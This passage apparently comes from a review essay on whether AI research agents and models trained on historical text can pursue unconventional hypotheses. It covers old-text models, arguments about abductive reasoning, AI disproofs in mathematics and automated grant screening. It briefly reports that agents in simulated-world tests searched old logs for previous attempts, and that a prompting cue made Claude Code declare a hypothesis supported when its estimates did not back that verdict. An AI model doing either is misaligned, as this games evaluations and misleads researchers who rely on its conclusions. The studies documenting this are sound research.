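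An agent that kept pursuing hopeless ideas or ignored most of its results would struggle to achieve this. *TasteVal* is therefore good evidence that the habits Ríos-García and colleagues found in older models need not prevent a current model from doing efficient research, at least in AI. But it doesn't show how the model treats unconventional ideas. If standard methods are enough to match the expert's score, an agent can save computing time by dropping every idea that seems unlikely to work, and would score better on the benchmark as a result. To find out, researchers would need to test whether efficient agents are less likely to solve problems where the best solution contradicts accepted practice.

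Efficiency could still help unconventional ideas, since less probable hypotheses become worth testing when tests take fewer resources. But an agent would have to deliberately lower its threshold for testing a hypothesis, and it could just as easily use the saved resources to run more tests of conventional ideas.

Jaffe and Sherburn also set the problems themselves, so *TasteVal* doesn't test the choice of what to study. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) examined that choice in political science by comparing models' work with the published work of one leading researcher. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Tang and Yang similarly found that agents usually proposed new methods for existing questions.

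### From results to a verdict

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, separated an agent's decision about whether results support a hypothesis from the analysis that produces those results. They used a study in which 73 teams of researchers had analysed the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, and had reached very different estimates. Two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, each repeated the task 20 times with no memory of earlier runs.

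The agents used a range of methods, and Codex's were as varied as the human teams'. Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run and Codex 18, while a sample of 20 human teams averaged 16 per team. Most estimates from both the agents and the people were compatible with no effect, and the agents' figures were broadly in line with the human ones. So on a question with a fixed dataset, repeated runs of one agent can produce much of the variety in methods that a group of researchers would. That offers some protection against dropping a hypothesis because of one unlucky choice of method.

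The verdicts were less robust, although telling an agent to take the role of a researcher with anti-immigration views changed its methods but not its overall estimates or conclusions. In the original human study, researchers' prior views were associated with both their methods and their reported results. But explicitly telling the agents to look for findings that supported the hypothesis raised the share of Claude Code's runs that declared it supported from 10% to 90%, even though its estimates hardly changed. Claude Code had mostly stopped applying a fixed rule for turning estimates into a verdict, such as requiring four of six results to be negative and statistically significant.

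This experiment pushed the agent towards accepting a hypothesis but never towards rejecting one. An instruction to be sceptical might produce the opposite error, as strict prompts did when models judged research plans in the study by Ho and colleagues. If so, an agent could test an unconventional hypothesis fairly and still discard it because of the wording of the request. If researchers wrote down the decision rule before the tests and had a program apply it to the estimates, the model would no longer decide whether to keep the hypothesis.

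## Tests that place a model before a known discovery

When an agent drops an idea, researchers rarely find out whether it was right to, because nobody tests the idea afterward. They can avoid this problem by using ideas that scientists have already tested. For example, they can take a model trained only on text from before a discovery and see whether it reaches that discovery.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed a demanding version of this test as a test of general intelligence. As The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports, he would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive something like general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. General relativity suits this test because it replaced Newton's theory, which nearly every physicist accepted and which fitted almost all the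 data.

An agent could fail this test and still treat unconventional hypotheses fairly, since very few physicists would have passed it. But weaker versions of the test could show how firmly a model sticks to the views accepted in its training text.

### Leaked text and scarce text

Talkie-1930 is one of the largest models trained only on old text. It has 13 billion parameters, and Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931.

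Later text still leaked into the training data, because some documents carry the wrong date and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents with anachronistic phrases, but Talkie-1930 can still give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. An earlier, smaller version could name the US president in 1936 and list laws he had signed. In a discovery test, a model could appear to work out relativity when it was repeating a single leaked footnote.

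Later text can also leak in during post-training. Levine and colleagues taught Talkie-1930 to hold a conversation partly by having one of Anthropic's Claude models grade its answers, and after this training the smaller version answered in bulleted lists. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues were stricter in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English written between 1700 and 1913. Each answer it was then trained to imitate could use only words from one old source passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this".

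Luo and colleagues tested whether TypewriterLM had knowledge from after its cutoff by measuring, in bits per byte, how improbable descriptions of historical events were under the model. An increase of 0.1 bits per byte makes a 100-byte description about a thousand times less probable. Levine and colleagues had used the same measure to study how well Talkie-1930 anticipates the future. Both models' scores were higher for events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's scores stayed fairly flat across the centuries. This is good evidence that the cutoffs mostly work, but an average over thousands of events can't rule out a single leaked passage about the discovery in question.

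The shortage of old text is harder to fix. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so all of the text comes from scans. Scanning errors make it much less useful. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, models trained on standard machine transcriptions performed 30% as well as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription systems make fewer mistakes but sometimes insert modern facts.

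Luo and colleagues compared several of these models on multiple-choice school science questions. Most questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25%.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
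| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Some questions probably concern things that nobody knew in 1900, which is unfair to the older models. When Levine and colleagues compared Talkie-1930 with a twin trained on the modern web, removing anachronistic questions roughly halved the performance gap. Even so, a model that does little better than guessing at school science is unlikely to rediscover modern physics.

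The old collections are also a poor match for what Einstein read. Both are almost entirely in English, but much of the physics leading up to general relativity appeared in German. The Royal Society's scientific papers are 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training text, although the scanned library books that make up most of the rest include some science.

Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. An earlier cutoff would leave less text. The models in these tests are therefore much weaker than the ones that run today's research agents, and the supply of old text limits how capable they can become.

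### GPT-1900 and the puzzles of early modern physics

Michael Hla's GPT-1900 comes closest to the experiment that Hassabis described. It has 3.3 billion parameters and was first trained on 22 billion tokens of text. Hla then trained it on more physics text, fine-tuned it to imitate example answers, and applied reinforcement learning using observations that the physics of 1900 could not explain (*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*).

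These observations included radioactive decay, blackbody radiation (the light that a hot object gives off), and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal only if the light's frequency is high enough, no matter how bright it is. For each one, GPT-1900 had to work out why its nineteenth-century physics failed.

This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and Hla says a later version performed best. The score shows some success at explaining the contradictions, but Hla gives no score from before the reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much that training helped. Hla also chose the version saved when the evaluation score peaked, so 0.58 somewhat overstates the model's ability.

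The problems gave GPT-1900 a lot of help, because each presented an observation that somebody had already identified as a threat to accepted physics. A physicist in 1900 had to decide which of many odd results mattered, and a research agent has to do the same. Reinforcement learning could have provided further hints. If the grader knew the modern answer, the model could have learned which kinds of explanation earn rewards without reading any later physics.

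Leakage is a concern here too. In *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla notes that the standard 22-billion-token model "includes some post-1900 data" and describes a separate line of models without it. The version that scored 0.58 seems to derive from the standard model. Planck published his account of blackbody radiation in 1900 and Einstein explained the photoelectric effect in 1905, so even a few years of leaked data could include the answers.

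Hla has also trained *GPT-1905*, which has the same number of parameters and whose training text covers Planck's early work but not special relativity. Giving both models the same problems could show whether five more years of literature help a model get closer to a discovery. But GPT-1905 was trained on about 40 billion tokens, nearly twice as many, so it might do better simply because it had more training data.

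### A model trained on Earth-centred astronomy

De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, went back further, to astronomy before Copernicus. He trained a model with 110 million parameters on 2,851 general books, after removing passages about the Earth's orbit, Copernicus, Galileo and related ideas. He then trained a copy on Earth-centred works such as Ptolemy's *Almagest* and Aristotle's *On the Heavens*. Each version completed 112 unfinished sentences 15 times, and a Claude model labelled the completions. One unfinished sentence described planets that sometimes seem to move backwards, and the model had to supply the cause.

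De Bernardis also gave the astronomy texts to Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary modern model that already knew that the Earth moves.

| Share of completions | Before the astronomy texts | After |
|---|---|---|
| Small model: mentions a moving Earth | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| Small model: clearly Earth-centred | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| Small model: no clear position | 41.0% | 54.8% |
| Qwen: moving Earth or Sun-centred | 21.4% | 2.7% |
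| Qwen: clearly Earth-centred | 8.2% | 15.9% |
| Qwen: uses premodern explanations | 35.2% | 65.4% |

The small model sometimes produced text saying that the Earth moves. One completion about the seasons included the phrase "the whole earth moves on its axis" among sentences that made little sense. About 94% of its completions were only partly coherent. De Bernardis says the results neither show nor rule out that a model trained on Earth-centred texts can reason its way to a Sun-centred system. He suspects that the main obstacle was the model's small size and its roughly 30 million tokens of training text.

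The model may not have come up with the idea of a moving Earth on its own. The version trained without astronomy texts made more statements about it, and the filter may have missed a passage in the fairly recent books among that version's general texts. Aristotle and Ptolemy also discussed a moving Earth in order to reject it, so a model could have learned the idea from their work.

The Qwen results are more relevant to research agents. Qwen had learned the modern view, but after it trained on texts that took the opposite view, it expressed the modern one about an eighth as often. De Bernardis attributes most of the change to style, since the model wrote more like a medieval scholar. Among completions that used premodern explanations, the Earth-centred share stayed at about 24%, but the Sun-centred share fell from 12.7% to 2.2% and more completions took no clear position. So a model can have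 learned an unconventional idea and still rarely mention it when it writes in the style of a field that rejects it. But the experiment had Qwen write plausible continuations rather than say what was true, and a direct question might have produced a different answer.

### Hiding the names of known discoveries

Researchers can test a more capable model by disguising a discovery that it has already read about. In an appendix, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters read pairs of rival explanations and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the evidence instead of patching the old theory. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Three pairs came from history and two were invented. The model saw each pair 12 times in each of three versions, one with the real names, one with every name replaced, and one with the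 names replaced and the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data removed.

| Pair of explanations | Real names | Names replaced | Names replaced, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented pairs | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five pairs | 87% | 48% | 53% |

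When the names were hidden, the model did no better than guessing overall. Relativity was the exception, because its formula contains a square root of 1 − *v*² that the model could recognise whatever the symbols were called. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* concludes that, on these five pairs, the model behaved as if it was recalling the answer rather than judging the explanations. If so, a model's support for quasicrystals today is weak evidence of how it would have treated Shechtman's pictures in 1982.

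The invented pairs don't fit that conclusion well. The model had no history to recall for them, yet its accuracy fell from 83% to 25%, a larger drop than on any historical pair. Replacing meaningful names may have made the argument harder to follow, for reasons unrelated to memory. The same paper notes that changing names can alter how well models do even at school arithmetic.

Excluding relativity, the model picked the reinterpretation in 17 of the 48 trials with names replaced (35%), and chose the more conventional explanation about twice as often. A consensus prior would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak because the 48 trials repeat only four questions, and even 48 independent guesses would be this lopsided about 6% of the time. The model is also small by current standards.

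*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, turns known discoveries into puzzles that leave out the usual terminology. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, instead has agents work out the rules of simulated worlds. A model can't have read those rules beforehand, but when old logs were visible in early runs, agents sometimes searched them for previous attempts.

### The argument that language models cannot jump

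The experiments so far don't show whether a better model would succeed. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models would fail whatever their size. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: deduction works out what follows from a rule, induction finds a rule that fits many observations, and abduction invents a cause or a new rule to explain something surprising. He thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abductive jump to new basic assumptions.

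His main example is general relativity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory had only one known failure, a tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had attributed to an unseen planet, Vulcan. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to reduce. It would probably have kept Vulcan, because adding a planet is much simpler than changing the geometry of space and time.

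Deduction could not have supplied the new assumptions either, since it has to start from them. Zahavy grants that a model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory, and might notice that Newton's physics conflicted with the accepted theory of light. But Einstein got his central assumption by imagining a person falling freely from a roof and realising that the person would not feel gravity. Zahavy thinks an AI system would need something similar, such as a simulated physical world it can act in.

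The argument about Vulcan describes a real risk for research agents, which may patch an accepted theory when they should question it. But human astronomers also believed in Vulcan. The example shows that most reasoners patch first, but it doesn't show that any one kind of reasoner can do nothing else. A model's training also doesn't determine what it can do afterwards. An agent trained only to predict text can still look for conflicts between theories.

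Critics have mostly attacked the claim about bodily experience. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises two replies. Zheng-Xin points out that the physicist Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction. But Feynman started from quantum field theory, which didn't exist in 1911. Farmer argues that some abduction consists of recognising that two separately developed ideas are the same. Einstein's insight may be an example, since it equated the mass that resists acceleration with the mass that gravity acts on. Farmer's reply seems stronger, because language models are good at comparing ideas from different fields.

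Balani and Panda add the case of Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with light only in fixed amounts. He was working on a problem in mathematical physics and didn't need to imagine a bodily sensation. They still think language models can't make such jumps, but for a different reason. In their account, Planck gave up a classical assumption because it led to a prediction of infinite radiation. They argue that a model with fixed weights faces no consequences for being wrong, so nothing forces it to abandon a rule. As support, they cite results in which models' accuracy fell from 100% to 17% on harder causal problems while the spread of their output probabilities barely changed.

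Those results suggest that models often don't notice when they are wrong, which is a serious weakness in an agent that has to decide which hypotheses to abandon. They don't show that a model cannot propose a new assumption. The software around a model can also penalize errors, for example by testing explanations and withdrawing resources from those that keep failing. The history is also less tidy than Balani and Panda suggest. Planck found his formula by fitting new measurements and only afterwards looked for assumptions that would justify it, so his discovery was partly inductive.

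### Testing one part of a jump

In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) isolated one measurable step, giving up a natural answer when the stated conditions rule it out. In their simplest puzzle, a hidden set lies between two known sets of one element each. With no other conditions, the natural answer is that the hidden set also has one element.

They then require a rule that rearranges the hidden set. The rule must move at least one element, restore the original arrangement when applied twice, and leave the links to the known sets unchanged. The hidden set can have at most three elements. One must stay in place because it is linked to the known sets, and at least two others must swap, so the hidden set must have exactly three.

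Fourteen models attempted 259 puzzles of this general kind. On the main set, three commercial models gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 attempts without the extra conditions, and the correct answer in 159 of 162 attempts with them. All the models together gave the excluded answer once in 13,300 attempts. Random guessing can't explain the successes, and the models were clearly able to drop a default answer.

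However, the puzzles supplied both the conditions and the form of the answer. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Einstein had to find his own conditions, and they leave the later steps of a jump untested. A research agent also seldom gets a condition that rules out the accepted view. More often, the evidence only makes that view somewhat less likely. In Zeevi and colleagues' experiment with fictional laboratories, the best answer beat the biologically expected one by a single constraint, and Claude Opus 5 usually missed it. Together, the two experiments suggest that models readily abandon a default when somebody excludes it outright, but do so less reliably when they have to weigh the evidence themselves.

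### What a failed attempt can show

None of the models trained on old text can show whether a large model must fail. A model with 110 million parameters that struggles to write a coherent paragraph would fail to reach a Sun-centred system whether or not Zahavy is right. To test his claim, researchers would need a model that is good at everything else physicists did in 1911 and fails only at the jump.

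A little evidence suggests that larger models trained on old text are better at going beyond it. Levine and colleagues showed several such models examples of Python, a programming language created decades after their training cutoff, and asked them to write new programs. The models did far worse than modern ones but improved slowly and steadily with scale. Their only successes were one-line programs or small changes to an example, such as changing a plus to a minus to decode a cipher. Developing a new theory is much harder, and nobody knows whether larger models would improve enough to do it.

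One failed attempt would also be weak evidence about a large model. Thousands of physicists had access to roughly the same information as Einstein. If a model had a one in a thousand chance of finding the theory on each attempt, it would fail 100 times in a row about 90% of the time. Running it thousands of times would probably produce the theory at least once, but someone without hindsight would have to pick it out from the wrong ones. Recent AI discoveries in mathematics don't settle the matter either, because Zahavy's proposal about simulated experience concerns the physical sciences.

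For research agents, testing whether these models can recognise a good idea would be more useful than testing whether they can invent one. Researchers could give Talkie-1930 a list of 1920s proposals that includes continental drift and some equally odd ideas that later failed, and ask which ones deserve more fieldwork. If the model ranked drift near the bottom, its consensus prior would be a likely cause, since the test would not require it to come up with the idea. The failed ideas would show whether it could tell good odd ideas from bad ones or ranked all odd ideas low. Researchers would first have to check that its training text contained no later geology.

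## The record of systems in use

In 2026, AI systems overturned several claims most experts accepted, mainly in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In other fields, the record is mostly screening tools and studies of how closely AI-assisted work follows the existing literature.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place *n* points in a plane. Points spaced along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid so that a longer distance became the unit. In a square grid, each point away from the edges has 4 neighbours at distance 1 but 16 at distance √65, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 therefore gives about 8*n* pairs. By using numbers with more such sums as the grid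 grows, Erdős reached

*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*)

pairs, where *C* is a constant. The exponent gets closer to 1 as *n* increases, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that, for infinitely many values of *n*, there is an arrangement with at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) pairs, where *δ* is a fixed number above zero. OpenAI (2026) reports that the mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that *δ* can be 0.014.

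The points of a square grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, the numbers *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems. The natural way to do this is to choose one system and take more and more points from it, but Sawin explains that this just gives Erdős's result again, whichever system you choose. Someone who tried it would conclude that the choice of system doesn't matter. The model instead used an infinite sequence of larger and larger systems. Number theorists already knew that suitable sequences exist, but hadn't expected them to matter for a question about points in a plane.

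Nine outside mathematicians checked and simplified the proof. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) write that perhaps most experts had believed the conjecture. These experts had some evidence, since mathematicians had proved similar statements for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. Nobody had improved on Erdős's arrangement in 80 years either, but that was weaker evidence than it seemed because, according to Scientific American, experts had put more effort into proving the conjecture than into disproving it.

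Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, had thought about the problem a little but never considered trying to disprove it. Jacob Tsimerman did briefly look for a counterexample using other number systems. He thought of letting the number systems grow, but such calculations are hard to follow and often lead nowhere, and he made no progress. Thomas Bloom lists four things a mathematician would have needed to succeed: a lot of time for the problem, a serious intention to disprove the conjecture, a belief that other number systems were worth exploring, and knowledge of the relevant theory. If one good mathematician in ten met each condition, independently of the others, one in ten thousand would meet all four.

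Arul Shankar, who read the model's written reasoning, reports that the model spent a large majority of it trying to construct a counterexample, the unpopular side of the question. Shankar thinks the model has some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a tendency to attempt constructions. A model that attempts a construction on every problem would have looked for a counterexample here without judging that the experts might be wrong. The outside mathematicians saw only an edited version of the reasoning, so they couldn't tell which of these traits led the model to look for one.

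Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest series of hints that an expert would need to reconstruct it. "Look for a counterexample" is a one-bit hint if a proof and a disproof seem equally likely. Gowers says it was worth more here because he had thought a disproof very unlikely. By the usual formula, log₂(1/*p*), the hint is worth about 4.3 bits to someone who gives a disproof a 5% chance. He guesses the remaining hints would be fairly short, since many of the ideas were already in the literature. Much of what was unconventional about the proof was therefore the decision to look for a counterexample.

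Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes that a group with the same expertise could have found a counterexample, if it had tried, in about the time the nine spent studying the model's. Nobody had a particular reason to try. In this case, a model pursued an unconventional hypothesis to which people had given too little effort. A week after the announcement, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, human researchers adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture.

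### Two assumptions about hard problems

In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted two standard assumptions of theoretical computer science in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and the usual method takes about *n*² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, and the usual method takes about *n*³ steps. Computer scientists had assumed that no method could reduce either exponent by a fixed amount, and had used these assumptions to argue that many other problems could not be solved much faster than by known methods.

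An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two authors simplified and strengthened it. The exponents fall from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. The result matters for theory but not for running programs, since for a list of a million numbers the first reduction would save about 1% of the steps, before counting any extra work the new method requires.

This is a less clear case of overturned belief than the unit distance conjecture, because researchers can build on an assumption without being sure it is true. But many people would have been glad to find a faster method, and their long failure to find one was a fair reason to think none existed.

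### How often AI results overturn a conjecture

These examples are famous because they were surprising, so they can't show how often models pursue unpopular hypotheses. For that we need results that weren't selected for surprise. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

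On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 counterexamples among the results. That is 21% of the number of problems, nearly the same as the previous figure.

By these counts, AI systems seem to overturn conjectures nearly as often as people do. The counts aren't evidence that models avoid contradicting accepted conjectures, since a model that always agreed with the literature would produce almost no counterexamples. They also don't support some mathematicians' suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples. Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the unit distance conjecture rather than proved it, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

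But the share of counterexamples is only a rough measure of unconventional work. Mathematicians already doubted some of the conjectures that later proved false, and a proof can be as surprising as a disproof. The October release included a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain zeros of a function connected to the prime numbers all lie on the centre line of a strip. The model proved that no zeros lie in the outer eighth on either side. Experts believed this but thought a proof was far out of reach. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens writes that he had considered such a result "complete science fiction". The unlikely hypothesis here was that some available method would work. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full Riemann hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models.

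Published results also leave out the failures. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results on roughly 9% of them. The other 3,600 or so may include false conjectures that the model tried only to prove. OpenAI released the prompts for just ten results, so outsiders can't tell whether the other prompts told the model to consider both a proof and a disproof. If they did, a person deserves some of the credit for the model's open-mindedness. Daniel Litt, one of the nine mathematicians who checked the unit distance proof, said in an Epoch AI interview, *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, that models' approaches to a problem are much less diverse than human mathematicians' approaches. If so, repeated attempts may all miss the same disproof.

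### Who chose the problems

People chose the unit distance problem. OpenAI was testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that Lijie Chen used the model and that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. Bloom had done much of the preparation on his website of Erdős problems. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Erdős sometimes stated a problem ambiguously, and Bloom worked out the most sensible version.

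This makes mathematics a much easier case for research agents than most other sciences. Once someone has written down a precise conjecture, it is either true or false, so an agent doesn't need to come up with the unconventional possibility, only to put enough effort into it. In 1980, by contrast, the hypothesis that a bacterium causes ulcers was not on any list of open problems in medicine.

Litt observes that a human mathematician picks a few questions and tries to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI results have come from working through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. An agent that works through a list spends time on questions an expert would have skipped, which helps neglected hypotheses as long as somebody has put them on the list.

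### Why a proof checker protects an unlikely idea

A proof checker is a program that reads a proof in a formal language, such as Lean, and checks whether every step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. Its result doesn't depend on what most researchers believe, so a disproof of a conjecture has to pass the same test as a proof, even if a thousand papers assume the conjecture is true. An LLM judge was trained on those papers, and they may influence its verdict.

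A checker also almost never accepts a false result, which matters most for unlikely ideas. Suppose a hypothesis has a one in a thousand chance of being true, and a test detects 60% of true hypotheses. If the test also gives a positive result for 5% of false ones, a positive result raises that chance to only 1.2%. An agent would need several more positive results before it could believe the hypothesis, and might reasonably give up first. If the test instead passes only one false hypothesis in a million, a single positive result raises the chance to 99.8%.

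Reliable checking also saves the effort of following up false alarms. In the earlier example with one searcher, that effort raised the threshold for testing a hypothesis from a probability of 3.3% to 4.9%. With a checker, the threshold would stay at 3.3%, and it would be lower if the search took less effort. Leech and colleagues report that each result in the October release took an average of three hours of ordinary computing, although the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis probably took far more. When searches take so little computing, an agent can reasonably look for many disproofs that it is unlikely to find.

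Human checkers have to decide whether a proof is worth checking. Victor Wang, who worked on the simplified unit distance proof, notes that its final argument takes only a few pages and that people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer one. A reader has good reason to put aside a 200-page proof of an implausible claim. The paper on the Riemann hypothesis was 199 pages long, but it came with a Lean proof that a computer can check.

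The checker only confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement. A person still has to check that this statement means the same as the original problem. That was easy for the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, because the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function. It can be much harder when a problem involves many new definitions. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October, three of the proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs.

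A checker also helps only once an agent has a complete proof. Until then, the agent has to rely on its own judgement, or another model's, to decide whether an argument is worth continuing. A failed search for a counterexample doesn't show that none exists, and a short search is particularly weak evidence.

Left to Solve, a public website, lets anyone send an agent to work on its list of 57,410 open problems and uses a proof checker to determine whether a solution counts. The site also keeps a "graveyard" of failed attempts with the reasons for each failure. Such records could give agents some of the information about failures that published papers leave out.

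### A hypothesis about gene transfer in bacteria

Laboratory scientists have nothing like a proof checker, so the best-known test of a research agent in biology used a question whose answer the scientists already knew. José Penadés and his group at Imperial College London had spent years studying pieces of DNA that are found in bacteria and spread with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. One family of these elements turned up in many species, and nobody had explained how it crossed from one species to another.

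The group found that the elements build their own protein shells and attach tails taken from various phages. The tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter, so an element that uses many kinds of tail can reach many species. Before publishing this, the group asked Google's AI co-scientist the question. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a mechanism of gene transfer crucial to bacterial evolution* (Penadés, Gottweis and colleagues, 2025) reports that its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding. Some of the AI's other four leading hypotheses gave the laboratories new lines of research.

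Critics object that earlier papers contained much of the answer. New Scientist (2025), in *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*, pointed out that the system had received a 2023 paper by the same group, whose title already included the finding that these elements steal phage tails to spread. The missing step was that the tails could come from phages of other species. Penadés agreed that the pieces were already published and said the system had put them together.

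The objection shows that the hypothesis was less original than it first seemed, but the missing step is still interesting. In 2023 the scientists thought that an element could take tails only from phages in the same cell. The co-scientist's hypothesis didn't include that limit. The system may have rejected an assumption that had held the experts back, or it may never have taken the assumption into account. Either would help an agent here, but an agent that overlooks well-founded limits will also propose many hypotheses that can't be true.

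The hypothesis also didn't contradict anything the field firmly believed, so the case is weak evidence about ideas like Wegener's. The scientists could recognise the right answer immediately because they had already done the experiments. A group without those results would have had to choose which of the five hypotheses to test and then spend months or years finding out whether it had chosen well.

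### Automated screening of grant applications

Some research funders, including the "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain, already use AI to help decide which applications experts will read. According to *Nature*, the foundation's tool flagged 122 of 714 applications as unlikely to succeed, and people who checked those 122 returned 46 of them (38%) to consideration. If the foundation had rejected everything the tool flagged, it would have lost those 46 with no sign that anything had gone wrong.

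The figures show that human checking can restore a large share of the ideas that a screening tool would drop. The 46 applications returned to the competition were not necessarily good, because returning an application takes less confidence than funding it. The figures don't show whether unusual applications were more likely to be flagged.

An Indian comparison shows what might happen without that check. In *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026) screened 959 proposals to a national programme with a language model and with a simpler method that looked for keywords chosen by people. A committee had already sent 323 of the proposals on to expert review.

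| | Keyword method | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals passed | 370 | 244 |
| Committee's choices passed | 255 | 148 |
| Committee's choices missed | 68 | 175 |
| Share of passed proposals that the committee chose | 68.9% | 60.7% |

The language model missed 54% of the 323 proposals that the committee chose, partly because it passed only 244. Even if the committee had chosen all 244, the model would have missed 79. But it was also less accurate than the keyword method, so the small number it passed doesn't explain all of the difference between the two. It still did better than chance, since a random selection of 244 would have missed about 241.

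The strictness came largely from the people who set up the test. They added fixed rules that rejected any proposal containing certain phrases outside the programme's scope, and they asked the model only whether a proposal's objectives fitted the programme's themes, not whether the research was novel or good. The result is therefore evidence that a screening step can reject many proposals that people would keep, as the strict prompts did in the experiments on judges, but not that the model was biased against unconventional ideas.

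Nagarajappa and colleagues argue that screening should be judged mainly by the good proposals it loses. If a weak proposal gets through, experts can reject it later, but they never see a good one that the screening removed. The same applies to a research agent that filters its hypotheses before testing them.

### Economics papers written by agents

Agents may also be rewarded for staying close to existing work. The Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the University of Zurich has agents write complete economics papers using public data. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, compares the papers in pairs, and the results are used to rank them with a chess-style rating system. In *Following the Crowd*, Zampa (2026) examined whether papers on familiar subjects ranked higher.

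Zampa compared each paper's abstract with 1.67 million economics abstracts and found the 100 most similar. The paper's "literature support" is the average of

e^((*s* − 1)/*τ*)

over those 100, where *s* is the cosine similarity and *τ* sets how quickly the weight falls as similarity decreases. If *τ* is 0.1, an abstract with a similarity of 0.9 contributes 0.37, and one with a similarity of 0.7 contributes only 0.05. A high score means that a paper has many close neighbours.

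Among 928 papers by agents, an increase of one standard deviation in literature support was associated with a rating 45 points higher. On the usual chess scale, a paper with that advantage would beat an otherwise equal one 56% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 7 to 83 points, or from 51% to 62%, so the effect could be trivial or fairly large. The judge had been instructed to reward new questions that challenge conventional wisdom, which makes the result more striking.

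Zampa found no clear relationship among 41 papers by people, and takes this as a sign that agents write better papers on familiar subjects. If the judge simply preferred familiar subjects, it should have favoured them in human papers too. But 41 papers are too few to provide strong evidence for this argument. The estimate for human papers was 11 points, with an interval from −34 to 56, which includes the 45 points found for agents. With a second, more cautious rating, the difference between agents and people was barely statistically significant.

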